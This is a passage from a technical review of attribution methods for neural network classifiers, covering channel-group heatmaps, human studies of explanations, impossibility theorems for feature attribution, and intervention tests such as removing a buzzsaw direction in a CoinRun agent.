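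Grad-CAM's maps were shown without example images, so their advantage over integrated gradients is better evidence that a deeper layer can help people. But that advantage could still come from the smoothness of the maps. Rao and colleagues found that blurring greatly improved integrated gradients on some networks, and no group in this study saw blurred pixel maps.

People's opinions of the explanations poorly reflected how much they had learned. The group shown integrated gradients was the most confident, at about 77%, but had the worst results. Participants rated integrated gradients and LRP the clearest and CRP the least clear. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that CRP gave some people too much to take in, which is a reason to combine channels into a few groups.

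However, they also found channels that would be misleading if grouped. Four channels in another VGG-16 all responded to buttons and had similar activation maps. When the network classified a remote control, the two channels for round buttons supported the answer, the one for keyboard keys counted against it, and the fourth had no effect. For a laptop, the round-button channels counted against the answer and the keyboard channel supported it. A single "buttons" map would hide these opposing effects, just as grouping channels 1 and 4 did in the earlier four-channel example.

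### Predicting the network's answers

In the border study, participants already knew which feature might be a problem. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a doctoral thesis, describes a more general test of whether people can learn to predict a network's answers. Participants study five images with the network's answers, then predict its answers for seven new images. The first experiment used a GoogLeNet that had learned to tell huskies from wolves from a biased set of photographs. Knowing what the animals look like therefore helps participants little, because they have to work out what the network uses instead.

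One group saw explanations during training and another saw none. A third group saw maps of generally eye-catching areas, unrelated to the network. This tested whether any extra picture would make people pay more attention. People who saw these maps were worse at predicting the answers than people who saw no explanation.

*CRAFT* used this kind of test for learned directions, and its explanations significantly improved people's predictions in two of three scenarios. Here too, participants saw example crops for each concept, so they could have learned what the network looked for without using the heatmaps. The researchers also tested a version without the heatmaps, which helps separate their effect from that of the crops. But they compared learned directions with other explanation methods, not with groups of channels from the same layer.

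*VisionLogic* (2025) uses a similar task, with a control group that sees no explanations during training. All participants then predict the network's answers from images alone. This is a good test of learning because participants can't read the answer off an explanation.

### Studies that ask for ratings

Researchers have recently run several studies of how understandable people find explanations. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran the most useful one for comparing channels with learned directions. They sampled 200 directions from FaCT, their network with a built-in sparse autoencoder, and 60 channels from a similar network without one, taking half of each sample from an early layer and half from a late one. Thirty-eight volunteers saw the ten images that most activated each direction or channel, with heatmaps, and rated how interpretable it was on a five-point scale. The volunteers rated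 the learned directions far more interpretable at both depths.

Both kinds of parts came with the same number of images and the same kind of heatmap, so the examples alone can't explain the difference. This is therefore the fairest comparison of channels and directions among these studies, although the volunteers rated the parts without predicting anything.

The researchers also showed some directions with and without heatmaps. The heatmaps raised ratings, by about half a point on average for early layers. The detailed results cover directions that had scored 2.5 or less without a heatmap. Some of these low scores were probably due to chance and would have risen in a second group anyway, so the true benefit may be smaller.

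*LLEXICORP* (2025) adds written descriptions to the channel maps from CRP. Participants agreed with the highlighted areas only 61% of the time, often because they weren't sure whether the concept was there. When they accepted both the visual pattern and the highlighted area, they found the explanation useful 89% of the time. Their agreement was considerably lower for the next four concepts than for the most important one. This is a concern for group maps because the less important groups are supposed to add what a single map leaves out.

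Two studies from 2026 show that the answer depends heavily on what participants are asked to do. In *ConEx*, 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and tried to find the matching concept among five from the same class. They also described the concepts they recognised in one or two words, so the researchers could measure how well people agreed. Someone could do well on the matching task just by noticing which pictures look alike, without knowing how the concept affects the network's answer.

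In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants compared four heatmaps, including one from Grad-CAM, and chose the one they found clearest and most accurate. But people can't judge accuracy without knowing which pixels the network used. They are likely to choose the map that best marks the object, even if the network relied on the background. The study didn't include channel groups.

### What would isolate the effect of grouping?

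No published study appears to compare group maps with a single map from the same layer while holding everything else constant. Zhao and colleagues write that TextCAM improves human understanding, but their experiments had no participants. Kondapaneni and colleagues used experts' outlines of bird features instead of a human study, partly because they doubted that non-experts could judge explanations for such a specialised task. The pathologist who examined Bajger and colleagues' groups recognised tissue structures in them but didn't use them to predict or correct the network's answers.

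| Study | Parts in the explanation | Task | What else could explain a gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Pixels | Judge whether a caption mattered | People did little better than guessing |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered photographs | Single channels | Predict a channel's response | The explanation was only example images |
| Achtibat and colleagues | Single channels | Judge whether a border mattered | Example images |
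| *CRAFT* | Learned directions | Predict the network's answers | Example crops |
| Parchami-Araghi and colleagues | Single channels and learned directions | Rate how interpretable they are | Both had examples, but the networks differed |
| *LLEXICORP* | Single channels | Rate the explanations | Written descriptions |

A study of grouping could calculate one set of attributions at one layer and show it to different people in different ways:

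- **Single map:** all the channels added together.
- **Meaningful groups:** the same attributions divided into five groups.
- **Random groups:** five groups of the same sizes, with channels assigned at random.
- **Learned directions:** five directions from the same layer, with a map of the residual.

A fifth condition could use a pixel map blurred to the same coarseness, to test whether the layer matters. The random groups would show whether any benefit came from the groups' meaning or just from having several maps. This control is important because random subspaces gave more than half of the improvement in Chormai and colleagues' automatic test.

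Half the participants in each condition would also see example images, the same number in every condition. For the single map, these could be images in which the whole layer contributed most to the class. Written labels would need a separate test, since a word such as "striped" could help people even if the map beside it were wrong.

A good task could use the cubes and balls from Zhao and colleagues. Participants could study a network that uses either colour or shape, then predict its answers for objects whose colour and shape indicate different classes. A single map looks nearly the same for both networks, so meaningful groups should help here if they help anywhere. If the cue were a black border instead, its location alone would give the answer, and a single map might work just as well.

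Such a study would be feasible. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct with 80% probability takes about 350 independent answers per condition, or 3,500 for all five conditions, each tested with and without examples. Answers from the same person aren't independent, so the study would need more than that, but Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 responses for their comparison of nine networks.

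## Do the group maps show what the network used?

A group map can be easy to read but misleading. A map that credits a Labrador's ears is only useful if the ear channels affected the score. Completeness can't guarantee this, because the attributions can add up to the right total even when they are divided misleadingly among the groups. To find out whether the network used a group, someone has to change the group and see how the output changes.

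### What a complete attribution can hide

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that with a large class of attribution methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a user may do no better than guess whether a small change to one feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it the same.

The methods in this class are complete. They are also linear in the sense that if a function is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

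A single activation is enough to show the problem. Suppose a channel has an activation of 2, the baseline is 0, and the rest of the network computes one of these functions:

| Rest of the network | Attribution | If the activation rises slightly |
|---|---|---|
| $a/2$ | 1 | The score rises |
| $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$ | 1 | The score falls |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$ | 0 | The score falls |

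With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to be $F(2) - F(0)$, which doesn't depend on the slope at 2. A positive attribution therefore doesn't mean that more of the feature would raise the score, and an attribution of zero doesn't mean that the feature is irrelevant.

Bilodeau and colleagues show how to build such examples in general. They choose any behaviour for the function near the feature's actual value, and any number for the attribution. Outside that neighbourhood, they make the function a straight line. They then adjust the line's slope, which changes the function's value at the baseline, until the attribution equals the chosen number.

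Now suppose someone uses attributions to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer for any model with the first behaviour, and the sensitivity the lowest for any model with the second. The theorem states that

$$\mathrm{specificity} \le 1 - \mathrm{sensitivity}$$

Flipping a coin gives ½ for both, and no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better combination. Adding the attributions in a group doesn't help, because the theorem also covers several features at once and a group's total adds no information to the separate attributions.

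This is a worst-case result, so the researchers also tested trained networks. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range in pictures of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance at predicting whether a brighter pixel would raise the score and at finding the pixels that mattered most. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did no better on images, although they sometimes did much better on tables of numerical data. This is a hard test because one pixel usually has very little effect on a classification, and it gives little evidence of how well attributions to channels would do.

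### How far the theorems reach into a network

The proof treats features as numbers, so activations can replace pixels and $F$ can replace the whole network. Whether the theorem applies depends on how many different functions $F$ could be. At the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, $F$ is linear, so the attributions correctly predict the effect of any change and the theorem doesn't apply.

If the feature maps come from a layer further from the output, the layers after it can make the function nonlinear. Even the second function in the table needs only two 1 × 1 filters and a layer that combines them. However, the theorem assumes that the network could respond to one activation in any way, whatever happens at other positions. A few convolutional layers that use the same weights everywhere may not be that flexible. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt attributions to a middle layer,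 but it doesn't prove that they are uninformative.

The theorem is also about small changes, while people usually want to know what would happen without a channel group. Completeness is more helpful for that question. In the one-feature examples, the attribution equals the drop in the score when the activation falls to zero. With two features, whether each attribution equals that drop depends on how the features interact. The table shows integrated gradients attributions for three functions of an ear activation $x_1$ and a snout activation $x_2$, both equal to 1.

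| Score | Attribution to each | Drop without one | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $x_1x_2$ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | ½ | 0 | 1 |

Together, the attributions always predict the effect of removing both features, because removing both takes the network to the baseline. Each attribution is larger than the effect of removing its feature alone when the other feature can replace it, and smaller when the network needs both.

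If the ear and the snout were in the same group, the group's total would be right in all three rows. Grouping can therefore help when it puts interacting features together. For input features, *Sum-of-Parts (2023)* proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it gives a positive result for attributions to groups. But its networks learn their groups during training, as part of making the prediction, so groups found afterwards in an ordinary network don't have the same guarantee.

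### Changing a group and watching the output

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs instead of relying on attributions. They estimate that detecting whether ten watermark pixels matter could take about 20,000 runs, and the count grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Scaling a whole channel group by one factor takes far fewer runs because only that factor varies.

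For a channel group, the test has four steps:

1. Record the score $F(a)$ and the group's total contribution.
2. Set the group's channels to zero at every position. If the group is a direction $v$, subtract the part of the activations that lies along it.
3. Run the rest of the network and compare the drop in the score with the group's contribution.
4. Repeat this with random groups of the same size, to check that removing any group wouldn't have had the same effect.

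In the earlier linear example with four channels, the score for "dog" was −3 and the dog group contributed 8. Removing that group lowers the score to −11, exactly as the attribution predicts. In a nonlinear network, a large gap between the predicted and actual scores means that the group interacts with others.

### The object groups in CoinRun

The fullest example of this approach comes from a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to avoid buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava pits to reach a coin at the end of the level. The game generates each level at random. Researchers trained the small convolutional network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to earn more reward, over about 2 billion time steps.

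The network receives one 64 × 64 colour image at a time and outputs a probability for each action. It also outputs a value function, which estimates the chance of reaching the coin, with a small discount for delay. The researchers explained the value function instead of a class score.

They attributed it to the third of the network's five convolutional layers because features in the other layers were much harder to interpret. The third layer seemed to locate objects, which the game rearranges between levels. The team had designed the network to be easier to interpret. It has no skip connections, and using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12 concentrated the object detectors in one layer.

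Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero produced the attributions, and NMF factorised them into groups. With four groups, one responded to buzzsaws, one to coins, one to enemies moving left, and one to the player or an enemy moving right. Most groups consisted almost entirely of one of the layer's 32 channels, so the factorisation mainly picked out the important channels.

Synthesised images showed only clouds of colour, so the researchers identified the groups from game images that activated them strongly. The game paints the player's speed into the top left corner as two grey squares, one of which turns white when the player runs right at full speed. The coin group also responded to this white square, so the meaning of a group can depend on the position in its map.

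The maps helped to explain some odd behaviour. When the value function jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step, the coin group's map was bright at a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall. When the value dropped from 94% to 85% in another case, the buzzsaw group responded to the player's grey-blue figure crouching against a mottled background. The image also contained a real buzzsaw, but the map attributed most of the effect to the player. Repainting the background shape or the player and running the network again would directly test these explanations.

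### Removing the buzzsaw group

To test the groups, the researchers edited the network so that its later layers could no longer receive a group's direction. For a direction $v$, they built the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

which removes the part of an activation vector that lies along $v$. They multiplied the next layer's filters by this matrix, which has the same effect as removing the direction at every position. They then ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure.

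| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made failures caused by buzzsaws about 34 times as common and hardly changed the others. This is strong evidence that the network used that direction to avoid buzzsaws. The enemy edit is a useful control because it shows that removing a direction doesn't automatically make the network hit buzzsaws. It did increase collisions with enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can turn around.

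The last row shows how often the original network failed when the buzzsaws were invisible to it. The edit increased failures by only about 39% as much as making the buzzsaws invisible did, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. Repeating the edit raised this figure to around 50% at most before the network's other abilities declined. The buzzsaw map therefore does not show all the information the network had about buzzsaws.

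The maps show attributions for the value function, but the edit was tested by its effect on failures, which depend on the actions the network chose. The results confirm that the group affects behaviour, but they don't show that the numbers in any particular map were right.

### Unexpected signs and the residual

Some contributions had surprising signs. In one image, the buzzsaw group had a positive contribution at one position and a negative one right next to it. The researchers' best guess was that when features tend to appear together, the network can divide an effect between them in many ways. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If seeing the end should raise the value by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

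A negative contribution from the wall could therefore describe the network accurately, even if it looks like a mistake. Removing the wall from the image lowers the value in one version and raises it in the other.

Images for which the network gave extreme values were harder to explain. When the player's figure activated the buzzsaw group, most groups had large positive and negative contributions. In such cases, much of the attribution was often in the residual. The researchers suggest that this is because NMF gives every image the same weight, so a few unusual images have little influence on the groups. Yet these are often the images people most want to explain.

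### Did more varied training produce clearer groups?

The researchers suspected that the groups made sense because the network had been trained on so many different levels. To test this, they trained two networks on each of seven fixed sets of levels. Two of the researchers judged eight groups from each network on whether the group consistently focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the value function made sense.

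| Training levels | New levels completed | Groups rated interpretable, average | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

The trend is clear, but the individual ratings are unreliable. One researcher scored a network trained on 100 levels at 52.5%, and the other scored it at 8.75%. The researchers didn't see the number of training levels, but could partly guess it from how smoothly the value function changed. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which could have exaggerated it. They call the results mainly illustrative.

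The criteria also mix up how sensible a map looks with how faithful it is. The networks trained on 100 levels seemed to have used irrelevant background objects to memorise how far away the end was. A map that highlighted those objects would have been faithful to the network, but the raters would have marked it down because background objects shouldn't matter.

### What happened when the coin moved

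In the original game, the coin is always at the end of the level. Another team later trained networks on this version and tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The networks usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The network from the original study, whose maps had shown that the coin raised the value function, did the same.

Those maps may have described the value function accurately in the original game. But they couldn't show whether the network would still go for the coin elsewhere, because the coin and the end of the level had always appeared together.

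When the second team computed the maps on the altered levels, the coin generally no longer had a positive contribution. One of the original researchers pointed out that this team had also used the altered levels to find the groups. If the coin's contribution was weaker there, NMF might have left out the coin direction even though it still had some effect. He suggested finding the directions on the original levels and applying them to the altered ones.

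He also noted that a weaker contribution could mean either that the early layers respond less to a coin in an unusual place or that the later layers make less use of that response. Comparing the coin direction's activation in both versions of the game would help distinguish these explanations.

### Finding the channels that are enough

Instead of removing a group that already exists, one can search for a set of channels that is enough to produce the class score. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, did this in GoogLeNet, in a layer with 528 channels and a 14 × 14 grid. They gave each channel a multiplier $m_k$ between 0 and 1 and looked for the mask

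$$m_n = \arg\max_m\; F(m \odot a) - \lambda\,\lVert \mathrm{sort}(m) - r_n \rVert^2$$

Here $r_n$ is a list of zeros followed by $n$ ones. The penalty compares the sorted multipliers with this list, which pushes the mask to keep $n$ channels and switch off the rest. The researchers repeated the search for different values of $n$ and chose the smallest mask whose score was at least as high as the original score.

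In one example, 25 channels were enough, about 5% of the layer, which would be a manageable number to sort into groups. However, a mask can raise the score by switching off channels that counted against the class. The 25 channels may therefore not have produced the original score on their own, and the original answer may have depended on a conflict between channels for and against the class, which the mask removed.

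A channel can also be enough to preserve the score without being necessary for it. If the score is $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ and both features equal 1, either feature alone gives the full score, so neither is necessary. Fong and colleagues formulated a version of their method that looks for what to delete, but for channels they used the version that looks for what to keep to preserve the score.

The channel experiments illustrate the chosen channels with images synthesised from them and a heatmap of their activations instead of their contributions. These experiments are examples, not a systematic measurement, so they show that the search is possible but not how often it finds the channels that a network normally relies on.

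### Learning attributions from removals

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, go further and define an attribution by how well it predicts the effects of removal. Their method, COAR, sets the weights of a random selection of filters to zero, records the output, and repeats this many times. It then uses linear regression to give each filter $k$ a number $w_k$ such that

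$$f(C') \approx b + \sum_{k \notin C'} w_k$$

where $C'$ is the set of filters that the method switched off. The output $f$ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

The researchers applied COAR to a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, using 100,000 random selections of 5% of the filters. To test the attributions, they switched off new selections and compared the network's outputs with those the attributions predicted. The average correlation was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for the next best method, which measures the effect of switching off each filter by itself. Conductance and another method based on integrated gradients had low correlations.

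This is direct evidence that attributions to hidden parts of a network can be poor predictors of what happens when those parts are removed. But switching off more than 1,100 filters across 49 layers changes the network far more than removing one group does, so the gradient-based methods might do better in a test that switches off fewer filters. Even COAR's correlation leaves over half of the variation unexplained, which is not surprising because COAR adds up separate effects and ignores all interactions.

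Shah and colleagues also used the attributions to choose filters to remove. They compared each filter's attributions on images whose predictions they wanted to affect with those on other images, and switched off the filters with the largest difference relative to its uncertainty.

| Goal | Filters removed | Accuracy on the targeted images |
|---|---|---|
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 | 66% → 20% |
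| Improve the worst group in Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs | 210 | 64% → 83% |
| Disable an implanted trigger | 25 | 37% → 84% |

The trigger was a blue square that the researchers added to half the training images of aeroplanes. They found the 25 filters using only ten pairs of images with and without the square. Removing these filters changed accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1 percentage point. The filters therefore form a group with a known effect, although nobody had to work out what any of them detects.

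COAR gives one number per filter and doesn't map where the filter mattered. Shah and colleagues warn that switching a filter off isn't the same as removing it. The later layers still receive its output, which is now an unusual value, and that value may cause part of the change in the score.

### Grouping channels by their contributions

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, tested whether groups based on contributions control a classifier better than groups based on activations. For each of 50,000 photographs, they used integrated gradients to attribute a ResNet-50's highest class score to layers throughout the network. They summed each channel's contributions over all positions and trained a sparse autoencoder on the results. The autoencoder's directions, which they call modes, are weighted groups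 of channels that tend to contribute together. These modes reproduced the contributions about as accurately as modes trained on activations reproduced the activations (average $R^2$ of 0.85 and 0.84, respectively).

For each class, the researchers found the mode whose strength best matched the presence of that class. They then removed the channels with the largest weights in that mode, or kept only those. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best modes, greatly reduced accuracy for that class and had little effect on others. Across all 1,000 classes, contribution modes identified the necessary channels more reliably than activation modes did, and eliminating a class required removing fewer channels when they were chosen from contribution modes.

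This is good evidence for factorising contributions instead of activations. It is compatible with the low correlations that Shah and colleagues found for gradient-based methods, because the tests measure different things. An attribution can rank the channels for a class well enough to choose which ones to remove, even if its values poorly predict how much the score will change.

The advantage was smaller in a vision transformer, where removing the chosen parts had less effect than in the ResNet. Activations could be misleading in the deeper half of the transformer, where removing the most prominent parts of a class's activation mode hurt other classes more than the class itself. Melander and colleagues suggest that some of those parts may represent a class while counting against it.

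Their method leaves out information that a group map would keep. In the early layers of the ResNet, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones at other positions, so summing over positions cancels them out. The main analysis of modes also uses only positive contributions, so it can't find a group that mainly provides evidence against a class.

### When two networks give the same answers

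A wrong attribution can look the same as a faithful attribution for a network that uses a strange strategy. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, avoid this ambiguity by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand. Each network receives a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds and detects one chemical pattern. The networks made no mistakes on millions of molecules, so the researchers know which atoms each answer depends on.

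For 11 of the 14 patterns, integrated gradients ranked all the atoms in the pattern above all the atoms outside it in every molecule tested. For another pattern, it did so in 85% of the molecules. In one failure, it gave a carbon atom outside the pattern more credit than some atoms inside it, although changing that carbon had no effect on the answer.

The error came from the path that integrated gradients follows, which fades in all the atoms together from a baseline of zero. At one stage, when the pattern was still faint, the extra carbon pushed the network towards its threshold. In the complete molecule, the output had already reached its maximum, so the carbon made no difference.

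The researchers then built another network for one of the patterns, with redundant messages between neighbouring atoms. It gave the same outputs for the molecules, but integrated gradients spread the attribution to atoms outside the pattern. This doesn't contradict implementation invariance, which applies only to networks that give the same output for every possible input. These two give the same outputs for whole molecules but can differ on the half-faded molecules along integrated gradients' path. Two image classifiers could likewise give the same outputs for every photograph and still get different attributions.

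Attributing to a middle layer would avoid any smearing caused by the layers before it, but not by the layers after it. But Matuszek and colleagues attributed only to the input atoms, and they warn that one can't tell from their networks how common the problem is in trained ones.

Another of the handmade networks detects fluorine together with an oxygen atom double-bonded to carbon, and its weights represent oxygen as a row of zeros. Integrated gradients gave the oxygen no credit because replacing it with the baseline of zeros changes nothing. An intervention that set the oxygen's values to zero would miss it for the same reason.

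### Testing the map as well as the group

The interventions on CoinRun, GoogLeNet and the ResNets changed channels or directions at every position, so they show that a group can matter, but not that its map is bright at the positions where it matters. The grid tests with disconnected photographs check positions, but only for single maps.

To test a group map, one could remove the group at only some positions and compare the new score with the one the map predicts. In the four-channel example, the dog group contributed 6 at the first position and 2 at the second. Removing it only at the first should lower the score from −3 to −9, and removing it only at the second should lower it from −3 to −5. Both predictions are exact because that classifier is linear. In a deeper network, gaps between the predicted and actual scores would show which parts of the map to distrust.

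Having only a few groups also makes it practical to look for backups. Removing one group may leave the output unchanged because another has the same effect, as in the $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ example. Ten groups have only 1,024 combinations, so a computer could run the later layers on all of them and find every such case for a photograph, which would be impossible with single channels. The residual should be one of the groups, since it may contain the backup.

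A useful check is to replace a group's activations with zero and, separately, with their average over other photographs. If both replacements lower the score by a similar amount, the drop is less likely to be a reaction to unusual values. Using the average can also show that a group's inactivity affects the score, which setting the group to zero cannot show because it is already inactive.

None of this shows that a group's name is right. The buzzsaw edit was convincing because the researchers could count collisions with buzzsaws separately from other failures. Labelled photographs could allow a similar check on an image classifier. If the "ear" label is right, removing that group should lower the Labrador score when the dog's ears are visible and change it very little when a hat covers them.
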